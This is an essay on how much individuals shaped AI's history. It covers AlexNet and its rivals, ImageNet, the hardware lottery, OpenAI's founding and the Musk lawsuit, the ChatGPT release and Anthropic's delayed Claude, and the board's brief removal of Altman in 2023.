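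So by January 2011 Cireşan had the method and the hardware. But his hardest test was a set of 50,000 training images, each only 32 pixels square, in ten categories. ImageNet had about 24 times as many training images and a hundred times as many categories. His report describes such networks as apparently the best image recognisers of their kind, provided that "there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size". ImageNet had been public since 2009, but his team did not enter its contest in 2010, 2011 or 2012.

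### The dataset

Fei-Fei Li, who created ImageNet, was probably harder to replace than the researchers who made the 2012 breakthrough with it. Her previous dataset, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images. When she began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Many colleagues doubted that existing programs could benefit from so much data. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images.

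Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut the work to two years. Li could afford to have three people check each image, though the project nearly exhausted her laboratory's money. A 2009 conference accepted her paper as a poster instead of a talk. She turned ImageNet into a contest to attract attention, and 11 teams entered in 2010. Fewer entered in 2011, and the winner barely improved on the previous year's result. Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

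Li had no equivalent of Cireşan, working on nearly the same thing with nearly the same tools. But cheap online labour was new, and someone else would probably have used it to build a very large labelled dataset before long, though whether that would have taken two years or eight is guesswork. Without such a dataset, a network as large as AlexNet would have had far too few examples to learn from, and a win on smaller images might have failed to persuade most researchers, as DanNet's wins did.

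### How long the delay would have been

One way to estimate the delay is to calculate how many years of ordinary progress AlexNet's result was worth. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three answers because the trend depends on how error is measured. Cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so counting percentage points can mislead. The table reproduces the calculation from the winning error rates.

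| Measure of error | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress at the earlier rate | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The values in the last column are one year lower than those in the column before it because a year of progress was expected in 2012 anyway. AI Impacts rounds the results to three, four and six years, and warns that two earlier contests are a very short trend. The figures are estimates of how long the older methods would have needed to catch up, and a second neural network could have arrived much sooner.

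The rivals' dates allow another estimate of the delay without Hinton's group. The dataset, the graphics cards and a working method all existed by January 2011, 21 months before anyone publicly combined them. If three equally good groups (Hinton's, Schmidhuber's and LeCun's) could have done it, the rival-teams formula implies a further wait of about two and a half years without Hinton's. This estimate relies on a single waiting time, which might have been unusually long or short.

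The wait was probably getting shorter. Cireşan's program ran two to three times faster when he moved to the next generation of Nvidia cards. Neural networks were also succeeding at speech recognition. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, Hinton said that two of his other students had slightly outperformed the existing technology in 2009, and that Google had a product based on the work by 2012. But none of the rival groups had shown interest in entering ImageNet, and the contest took place only once a year. A delay of about two years seems the best guess, but one year or four would not be surprising.

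The guess applies to removing only the 2012 entry. Removing Hinton from the whole history would have a larger effect, because he influenced some of his rivals. LeCun spent a year as a researcher in Hinton's laboratory in the late 1980s, and the speech work came from Hinton's students. Schmidhuber's group is the main reason to think that deep learning would have succeeded without him.

### What the win changed

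AlexNet persuaded researchers whom DanNet had not persuaded. Before 2012, according to Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, mainstream vision researchers did not believe that neural networks could match hand-designed features. AlexNet then won their own contest, ImageNet, by a margin too large to explain away. LeCun stood up after Krizhevsky's talk and called the result proof. By 2014 nearly all the contest's entries used deep learning. If Merton was right that discoveries depend on how many people are paying attention to a problem, shifting the field's attention to neural networks may have mattered more than AlexNet itself.

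The lead in accuracy did not last. The best error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014. In 2015 it fell to 3.57%, below the roughly 5% that a trained person achieves. It reached 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the contest.

The effects on who led the field lasted longer. Within months, Google paid $44 million for a company Hinton had formed with his two students, and Hinton worked at Google for the next decade. Sutskever went with him and later helped found OpenAI. Nvidia's cards became the standard equipment for training neural networks. Nvidia might well have benefited whoever won, since DanNet also ran on its cards. The careers of the three winners depended much more on coming first, just as Bell's fortune depended on beating Gray to the patent.

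### Persistence

The argument that one person made the difference relies more on the forty years before 2012 than on that year. In *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, Hinton told Mitchell that his doctoral supervisor in Edinburgh spent five years trying to persuade him to give up neural networks. Almost everyone there thought intelligence required explicit rules and symbols. Hinton found no permanent academic post in Britain and moved to San Diego, where two psychologists thought neural networks were worth considering. In 1986 he and two colleagues published the paper that popularised backpropagation, though he readily admits that several groups had invented the method before them.

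Neural networks fell out of fashion again in the 1990s. Researchers joked that putting the phrase in a paper's title reduced its chance of acceptance at a leading conference. Communications of the ACM names Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Schmidhuber as four "true believers" who carried on. The field could probably have survived losing any one of them, but if a few had changed subject, as many of their colleagues did, there might have been no rival close behind in 2012.

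Hinton persisted with neural networks, but he did not always foresee which methods would succeed. He withdrew as an author of a well-known book on neural networks shortly before it appeared, because he had decided that backpropagation was "a silly idea" and that another method, the Boltzmann machine, was the future. He now calls that a mistake. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he advises young researchers to keep an unpopular idea until they have worked out why it is wrong, and adds that most such ideas *are* wrong. Historians remember the stubborn people whose ideas worked, so his success is weak evidence of how often stubbornness succeeds.

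### The hardware lottery

A different explanation for the timing is luck with hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades. In 1973 Hinton ran a small neural network on a computer with 192 kilobytes of memory, which he shared with about forty people. AlexNet's weights alone would have needed more than a thousand times as much. However strongly LeCun believed in the approach, he could not have trained a network that size in the early 1990s.

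Nvidia had not designed its cards for neural networks either. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, hoped scientists would use CUDA for tasks such as weather simulation. Investors disliked the expense of CUDA, and its downloads fell for three years after 2009. Backpropagation happened to split easily into small parallel calculations, which is why *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) cites AlexNet as a case of the hardware lottery.

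Fast computing also helps researchers find ideas, because it lets them try more designs. Cireşan's team discovered by trial and error which designs worked. For one set of object images, they trained the same network 100 times from different starting points. Each pass through the images took 35 minutes on a graphics card and more than 35 hours on an ordinary processor, and the network needed about five passes. The whole experiment would have taken roughly 12 days on one card, but two years without it.

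Hooker's argument suggests that AI could more easily have taken a different direction, but that individual researchers had less influence over it. If video games had needed a different kind of chip, another approach might have won. Once graphics cards were cheap, though, several groups were in a position to make the breakthrough, so it mattered less which of them did. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also shape hardware, by writing programs for chips that are not yet common and so creating a market for them. Hinton did something like this in 2009, when he told a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards.

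The hardware lottery may be harder to escape now, as Hooker warns that specialised chips make it more expensive to pursue unusual ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* applies this warning to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Companies now build chips to run transformers efficiently, which puts any rival design at a disadvantage, even if it might be better in the long run.

### Later breakthroughs

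Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Schmidhuber claims priority here too, arguing that a simplified version is mathematically equivalent to networks his group devised in the early 1990s. Hinton told Mitchell that he had used a related idea in 1973. Part of the idea was therefore old, but these precedents aren't evidence that anyone else was about to build a transformer in 2017. The evidence that Google's team was replaceable is therefore weaker than the evidence that AlexNet's team was.

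Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a network will improve as it gets more data, computing power or adjustable weights. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published such results in 2017, and OpenAI published its own for language models in 2020, so the discovery that networks improve predictably with size did not depend on OpenAI. Given the three-year gap, individual judgment may have mattered more in deciding to spend a fortune on larger networks than in making the discovery.

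Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread fastest of all. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published comparable models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, in January 2025. Their speed shows how briefly a company can keep such a lead. It is weaker evidence of when they would have developed reasoning models if OpenAI had never tried, because they already knew that OpenAI had succeeded, and knowing that a problem can be solved is a large part of solving it.

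### Hinton's own verdict

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and said he partly regretted his life's work. According to Fortune (2023), he told the *New York Times* that he took comfort in "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done the work if he had not. Unlike most inventors, who have a motive to exaggerate their importance, Hinton had a motive to play his down, and he showed that he knew this by calling the thought an excuse.

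The remark is largely right about AlexNet. Cireşan had most of the same method on the same kind of graphics cards, and without AlexNet the breakthrough would probably have come a few years later at most. The remark is less convincing about Hinton's career as a whole, because he trained or encouraged many of the people who might have taken his place. It also leaves out the value of a delay, since two more years might have given others time to prepare.

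The remark covers only the work Hinton did. In the Nobel interview, he said he wished he had worried sooner about machines becoming more intelligent than people, which he had always assumed was far off. Schmidhuber's or LeCun's group could have built the network within a few years, but their contest results give no reason to think that either would have warned about this early.

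## Founders: the start of OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT

Hinton came to fear AI after helping to build it, but the founders of OpenAI started the laboratory because they already thought AI was dangerous and did not want Google to control it. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led the largest technology firms to race to release chatbots to the public. How much individuals mattered has to be judged separately for the founding and the release, because few people in 2015 could have started such a laboratory, whereas at least three companies had a working chatbot by late 2022.

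### DeepMind's first money

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, has argued since the early 2000s that a machine much more intelligent than people could kill everyone. In 2010 the institute he co-founded held a conference where Hassabis and Legg, who were then starting DeepMind in London, made contact with Peter Thiel, an investor who also funded the institute. By the usual account Yudkowsky introduced them, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. In a February 2023 tweet, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

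Altman's tweet is weak evidence about OpenAI because he was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop. The DeepMind story is more plausible. Introductions are usually easy to replace, but Yudkowsky's was harder to replace because few investors in 2010 would listen to a plan for building general intelligence. Without it, DeepMind might still have found other funding a year later.

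### The emails of 2015

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that Altman, Musk and other insiders thought DeepMind was the most likely to reach AGI first, and feared that Google would then have a monopoly on the technology.

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, with start-up-like pay for the researchers. Musk replied that evening that it was probably worth a conversation. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence that Musk's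 lawsuit and OpenAI's posts made public.

In his email, Altman combines two positions from the debate over determinism. He treats the arrival of AI as fixed and the question of who will lead it as open. This view is coherent, but it leaves out the possibility that a new laboratory would make the existing ones hurry. It is easy to overlook how a decision could affect the timing of AI when you believe that AI is coming in any case.

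By late June Altman planned for seven to ten people to begin work in a spare Y Combinator building. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and a foundation would own the technology. Five people (Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman) would decide how to use it for the good of the world. Musk agreed to everything. In July he and Altman met possible recruits over dinner at a hotel in Menlo Park, among them Greg Brockman, the former technology chief of the payments company Stripe.

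Fear of DeepMind shaped even small decisions. Musk first wanted to name OpenAI "Freemind", to suggest the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. On 11 December, the day of the public announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's recruits. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the founding team got $100,000 more the next day. Two months later Musk told Brockman to pay whatever top researchers cost, because DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

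In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI had hired from Google as its chief scientist, answered that OpenAI could share less as AGI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being, at least for recruitment.

### What Musk contributed

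In February 2023 Altman texted Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you," as Fortune (2026) reported. The text later became evidence in court. Altman was asking Musk to stop attacking the company in public, so he may have overstated Musk's role.

Musk's promises mattered more than the money he gave. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, so that they wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't. Most of the $1 billion never arrived. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) cites OpenAI's count that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million, which makes his share less than a third. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) gives his contribution as $38 million.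 But the researchers had to decide whether to join in December 2015, before anyone could know how much of the pledge would be paid.

Musk testified that he recruited Sutskever and that OpenAI also relied on his own connections for computing power. He said he was the only one who could get Satya Nadella of Microsoft to pick up the phone, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Documents support part of this account. In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang for an early unit of Nvidia's new supercomputer, and Huang promised OpenAI one of the first.

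Without Musk, Altman would probably have started something smaller. His draft of November 2015 described a nonprofit called YC AI, and Musk insisted that it be independent of Y Combinator. The smaller laboratory would have had a harder time keeping its recruits when DeepMind tried to hire them. Musk was running two other companies and Altman had written to him first, so without Altman he might not have done anything as organised. If OpenAI as it was founded needed both men, each had a counterfactual influence of 100% on it, though neither can fairly claim to have made it alone.

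### How long the safeguards lasted

The founders wanted a lab that differed from Google in its structure as well as its owners. Altman had suggested a Safety Board to act as a "second key", with bylaws requiring its consent before OpenAI released anything dangerous. The cost of computing soon complicated these plans.

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, had around 100,000. He thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still far more than donors were giving. OpenAI (2024) says in its timeline that it and Musk agreed on a for-profit company that summer. The timeline gives one litigant's version, but it reproduces emails in which Musk wondered whether the company should change course.

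They then fell out over control. One proposal would have given Musk 51.2% of the shares and the three other founders 11% each. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create. They said it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk replied that he had had enough. In January 2018 he told them OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google, and he left the board the next month.

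OpenAI had been purely a nonprofit for a little over three years when it announced a for-profit arm in March 2019, with a cap on investors' returns. It took $1 billion from Microsoft that year. The company also became less open, and by 2023 it was publishing few details of how it trained its best models, as Anchorage Daily News' *The man who unleashed AI on an unsuspecting Silicon Valley* (2023) noted. The nonprofit's board kept formal control, which it used in November 2023 to briefly remove Altman.

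### What the trial added

Musk's case against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft reached a jury in Oakland in April 2026. He argued that they had betrayed OpenAI's founding mission. On 18 May, after deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The trial's historical value therefore lies in its exhibits and testimony.

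The exhibits are the more useful of the two. In messages from 2015, Musk and Altman agreed to build AI more safely than the companies run by Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg, according to pretrial evidence reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They wrote the messages before either knew that OpenAI would succeed or that they would become enemies.

Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. The quarrel may well explain why Musk joined, but it can't be the whole explanation for OpenAI, because Altman made the proposal and his first email doesn't mention Page. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk also told the court that the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it from people trying to profit from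 it, and later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

The trial weakened Altman's credibility too. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Altman admitted to having "told the occasional lie" and that five witnesses called him dishonest. Shivon Zilis, who had carried messages between Musk and the other founders, did not support Musk's account of the founding commitments. The emails are more reliable evidence about 2015 than anything either man has said since. There are no comparable emails about the release of ChatGPT, so Altman's word matters more there.

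### Anthropic's founders leave

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* counts him among those responsible for the core technology behind ChatGPT. Like Altman and Musk when they founded OpenAI, his group distrusted the leading laboratory's approach to safety and responded by starting another one.

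*The race to dominate A.I* (Barrington Hills Observer, 2023), a reposted newspaper investigation, describes a recurring pattern in the field. AI founders justified their ambition by saying that only they had the morals and skill to keep AI from going rogue. They then quarrelled and split, and each split added a competitor that pushed the rest to move faster. The description fits OpenAI and Anthropic well, and it also fits xAI, which Musk started in 2023.

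### Who decided to release ChatGPT

ChatGPT began in early 2022 as a way to improve OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 often failed to produce what users wanted. A team thought it could correct this with reinforcement learning, which needed constant human feedback that conversation would supply. The product therefore relied from the beginning on a technique that safety researchers had championed.

The first testers of the chatbot that became ChatGPT were unimpressed because they didn't know what to talk to it about. According to Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues shelved it that autumn to work on assistants for particular professions, then returned to it in November after those assistants failed to catch on inside the company. Brockman told Kahn that the release was almost a last desperate attempt, and that he had doubted it would work.

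Altman claims the decision to release ChatGPT was his. In an interview a few months after the launch, he called it a rare "contentious unilateral decision" on something that other people at OpenAI "didn't really want to do". ChatGPT was already a sensation by then, so he had a reason to claim credit for it.

A colleague's account supports part of this. According to OODA Loop, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled that weeks before the launch the executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT, and that Altman strongly favored "just trying it". Lightcap worked for Altman, but he had no obvious reason to invent the meeting. Altman probably pushed for the release against reluctant colleagues. It is less certain that he made the decision alone, because the executives had debated it first.

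OpenAI's leaders did not foresee the effect of releasing ChatGPT. The company worried that the chatbot would be a dud, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), and put it online on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview", with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman. ChatGPT had more than a million users within five days. Altman had expected about a tenth of the excitement. He did not know that releasing the chatbot would start a race, which matters for judging his responsibility but does not change how much influence he had.

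### What Google and Anthropic had held back

Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, but had not given the public free use of it. Large companies remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users prompted into racist statements in 2016. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) argues that such episodes made them reluctant to release their most advanced systems, while a small company like OpenAI had much less reputation and money to lose. Google also had to protect its search business, which brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022. A program that answers questions directly might give people less reason to click on links.

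Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, for a different reason. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Amodei said that the company had an early version in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it for fear of starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. "Probably the world gained a few months," he said, according to NDTV. Once OpenAI had started the race, Anthropic felt free to join, and it launched Claude in March 2023. Amodei believes the company probably lost the lead in the consumer market because of the delay.

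Amodei has an interest in telling this story, but his estimate of the benefit is modest and fits the dates. If Claude was ready in the summer of 2022, ChatGPT's release in November came only a few months later. Some observers suspect that OpenAI heard about an early Claude demonstration and released ChatGPT sooner as a result. This is a guess, but if it is right, the world gained less from the delay than Amodei thinks. Either way, Anthropic's decision affected the speed of AI development only briefly, and had a much longer effect on who led the consumer market.

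### What followed

Google reportedly declared an internal "code red". In February 2023 it announced a rival chatbot, Bard, based on LaMDA. A promotional demonstration contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion of market value in a day, according to BD Brain Drip, an unsigned online course. The figure does not show how much of the loss the error caused, and investors may have been reacting to the embarrassment, the new threat to search, or both.

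Bard opened to the public in March. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". The Chinese search company Baidu was reportedly planning its own chatbot for March too, according to The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up*.

The money came to OpenAI even faster. In January 2023 Microsoft promised it up to $10 billion, which brought its total investment to $13 billion, and a sale of employees' shares valued the company at a reported $29 billion. Internal documents that Kahn saw show how little of this rested on existing business:

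| OpenAI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected revenue, 2022 | Just under $30 million |
| Projected loss, 2022 | $544.5 million |
| Forecast revenue, 2023 | $200 million |
| Forecast revenue, 2024 | Over $1 billion |

ChatGPT accounts for at most part of the $10 billion. Microsoft had already invested $3 billion, and OpenAI was in the middle of raising money when it released the chatbot. The company says the timing was a coincidence. ChatGPT may help explain the price and why other investors rushed to buy in.

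The effects have lasted. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI filed within about a week of each other to sell shares to the public.

### Whether someone else would have released it

ChatGPT had closer rivals than AlexNet, whose rivals had the method but had not entered the contest. Google and Anthropic each had a product comparable to ChatGPT and had decided not to release it. The technology was therefore highly replaceable, and the only doubt is whether another company would have been willing to release it. Bard and Claude both came out within four months of ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of that willingness, since both companies were responding to ChatGPT.

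A rough calculation shows how much the timing of a chatbot's release depends on companies' willingness to release one. If ChatGPT had never appeared, and Google and Anthropic had each had a 10% chance of releasing a chatbot every month, the average wait would have been about five months. With a 2% chance each, it would have been about 25 months. Adding a bold start-up with a 10% monthly chance to the two cautious companies would have cut the average wait from 25 months to about seven. The date depends mainly on the least cautious company, so restraint by the others delays a release only slightly once that company has a working product and little to lose.

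The claim that a similar product would have appeared within months is probably right about Altman's decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022. Other companies were bold enough to release AI products that year. Midjourney and Stability AI had quickly followed OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, with products of their own. The idea of a chatbot was also easy to come up with, and in July 2017 Sutskever had told Musk to expect convincing ones within three years. OpenAI was already testing GPT-4, which it put into ChatGPT in March 2023, so if Altman had lost the argument in November, the company would still have had a better chatbot to offer four months later.

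The claim is much less safe when applied to OpenAI. Without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-3 and no Anthropic, since Anthropic's founders learned their trade and met one another at OpenAI. The remaining developers would have been Google, which was reluctant, Meta, and start-ups that had no one to copy. The estimates below are guesses based on this evidence.

| Suppose this had been missing | Who might have acted instead | Probable delay to a popular chatbot |
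|---|---|---|
| Altman's push in November 2022 | OpenAI with GPT-4, Anthropic, start-ups, Google | Three to six months |
| OpenAI, from 2015 onwards | Google, Meta, start-ups | One to three years |

### How much the founders sped up AI

ChatGPT sped up AI development mainly through the money that followed its release. Part of its effect was just to bring existing technology out of the laboratory sooner, and Google could release Bard so soon because it had already built LaMDA. If ChatGPT brought the investment boom forward by six months, it also brought forward whatever the boom paid for by roughly six months. The gain would be smaller if a later boom had started with cheaper chips and caught up. It would be larger if a quieter product would never have set off such a boom, which is hard to dismiss because ChatGPT's success was such a large surprise.

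OpenAI had also helped its rivals before 2022. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, with evident pride, that DeepMind's latest work on simulated movement directly used one of OpenAI's published algorithms. The founders had set out to prevent DeepMind from winning, but within two years DeepMind was using their methods. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had left for Tesla, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that continuing to publish everything when OpenAI lacked the money to compete with Google might be making matters worse by helping Google "for free".

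The founders of OpenAI therefore probably sped up AI products by something like a year or two, and the underlying research by an unknown amount. A speedup of a decade would require the much stronger assumption that nobody else would have spent heavily on large language models. The founders had far more effect on which companies lead AI than on how fast it developed. Musk told the court that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent. By 2026, two of Google's main rivals were companies that had grown out of the effort to counter it.

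### Did safety advocates start the race?

Critics conclude that people who warned about AI have done as much as anyone to speed up its development. Yudkowsky's warnings helped DeepMind find an investor, OpenAI was founded out of fear of DeepMind, and Anthropic was founded out of distrust of OpenAI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, calls the resulting competition "a race to the bottom".

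Anthropic replies that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* also says that the company expects very rapid progress and considers safety research urgent. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one sympathetic reader accepted that safety researchers need capable models to experiment on, but asked how likely the strategy was to accelerate the race and how bad that would be. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, kouteiheika mocked the company's reasoning by pointing to its work for the American military. The commenter argued that the real danger was a few rich and powerful people keeping the technology for themselves, a worry close to the one Altman and Musk had about Google in 2015.

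The argument that AI would have come regardless of who founded these companies is more convincing about whether it would have come than about when. Google had the researchers and the computers, so advanced AI would still have been developed without OpenAI or Anthropic. But it would have arrived perhaps one to three years later, and people might have used that time to prepare. Anthropic's founders took the value of delay seriously in 2022, when they gave up a commercial lead to gain a few months.

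Anthropic's founders have since become less patient about releasing models. Some early supporters understood that the company would stay slightly behind the best models available, but in 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than those models. A company that stays behind has less influence over its rivals and less money for research, so companies that try to be at the frontier tend to end up racing. By competing, Anthropic's founders gained a say in how some of the most capable models are built and released. Google had no such founders in charge of its chatbot in 2022, but it still held back LaMDA to protect its reputation and perhaps its search business.

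## Chief executives: Altman in 2023 and Huang in 2026

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a year after he pushed for the release of ChatGPT, and took him back five days later. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 and returned after 11 days. These episodes are weak evidence of what either man contributes to AI. They resemble the sudden deaths that Jones and Olken used to study national leaders, since each company briefly had to manage without its leader, but neither man left by chance, and neither was away long enough to change how a chip or a model turned out. The episodes are much better evidence of who can overrule a company's board.

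### The board that dismissed Altman

In 2023 the board of the original nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and no duty to maximise investors' returns. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board. Altman owned no shares, so his only vote was the one he had as a director.

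On Friday 17 November four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Greg Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned the same day. The board's announcement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example, so employees and investors had no specific reason to lose confidence in him.

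By Monday the board had appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research group to run. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed it and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, the fifth day of the crisis, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, joined on the new board by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

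Shear had written two months earlier that AI development should slow from a speed of ten to one or two. He might therefore have followed a very different policy from Altman's, but he would have had almost nobody left to carry it out. Most of the researchers would have gone on working for Altman at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing and had a licence to its technology. The move might have delayed their work by some months, but it would mainly have handed the leading AI laboratory to one of the world's largest companies, which is roughly what OpenAI's founders had set out to prevent.

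### The bargaining power of technical staff

*Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary written by a venture capitalist after Trump returned to office in 2025, attributes the employees' power to supply and demand. Thousands of people could do most of the jobs at an ordinary software company, but an accomplished technologist told the writer that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art AI model. The number has since grown, but few can push the best models further, and standout researchers receive $5 million a year or more. A laboratory that loses such people cannot quickly replace them, because their training takes years.

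The employees' scarce skills would not have been enough by themselves, because employees who quit one at a time would have had to find new jobs and leave behind the computers and models they worked with. Microsoft's offer removed most of these drawbacks and let them leave together. Without the letter, Microsoft would have gained only two executives and perhaps a few of their friends. If the directors would not have yielded without both the letter and the offer, the staff and Microsoft each had a counterfactual influence of 100% on Altman's return.

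No single signature mattered nearly as much. If 400 threatened resignations would have been enough to make the directors give way, any one of the 700 signers could have refused without changing the result, though a few famous researchers might have led others to refuse too. Staff have this power only when a large majority wants the same thing, and in November 2023 both loyalty and money gave OpenAI's staff reason to support Altman. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the company would have been worth far less without its chief executive or most of its researchers. The letter doesn't show how many people signed out of admiration, how many for the money, and how many because their colleagues had.

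The Brookings commentary argues that AI workers could use the same strength to make AI safer, for instance by electing a representative to the company's board or by setting up a works council, a body through which employees advise management. It concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model, that executives control the enormous budgets for training, and that people who resign in protest make room for others. The writer invests in AI companies and relied partly on conversations with laboratory staff, who may overrate their importance. AI workers' leverage also depends on their scarcity, so it will shrink if many more people, or AI systems, learn to do the work.

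### What inquiries and testimony added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to that summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board removed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

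Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast interview two months later. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. Her account can be reconciled with WilmerHale's, because directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them about safety have a reason to remove him even if no particular product alarms them.

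In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo against Altman for the other directors. Many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. He also said that during the crisis the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, but no merger followed. That would have changed who leads AI far more than a new chief executive would, so the outcome was less inevitable than Altman's quick return suggests.

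Witnesses at the 2026 trial who called Altman dishonest partly supported the board's complaint, but they could not show that dismissing him was wise or that the directors had prepared for what followed.

### OpenAI after his return

The directors lost their influence after their attempt failed. Toner and McCauley had no further say in the company, and Sutskever left in May 2024 to found his own laboratory, Safe Superintelligence. He and Jan Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in the same week as Sutskever, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,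 estimated that summer that about half of the 30 or so people working there on the safety of very advanced AI had left.

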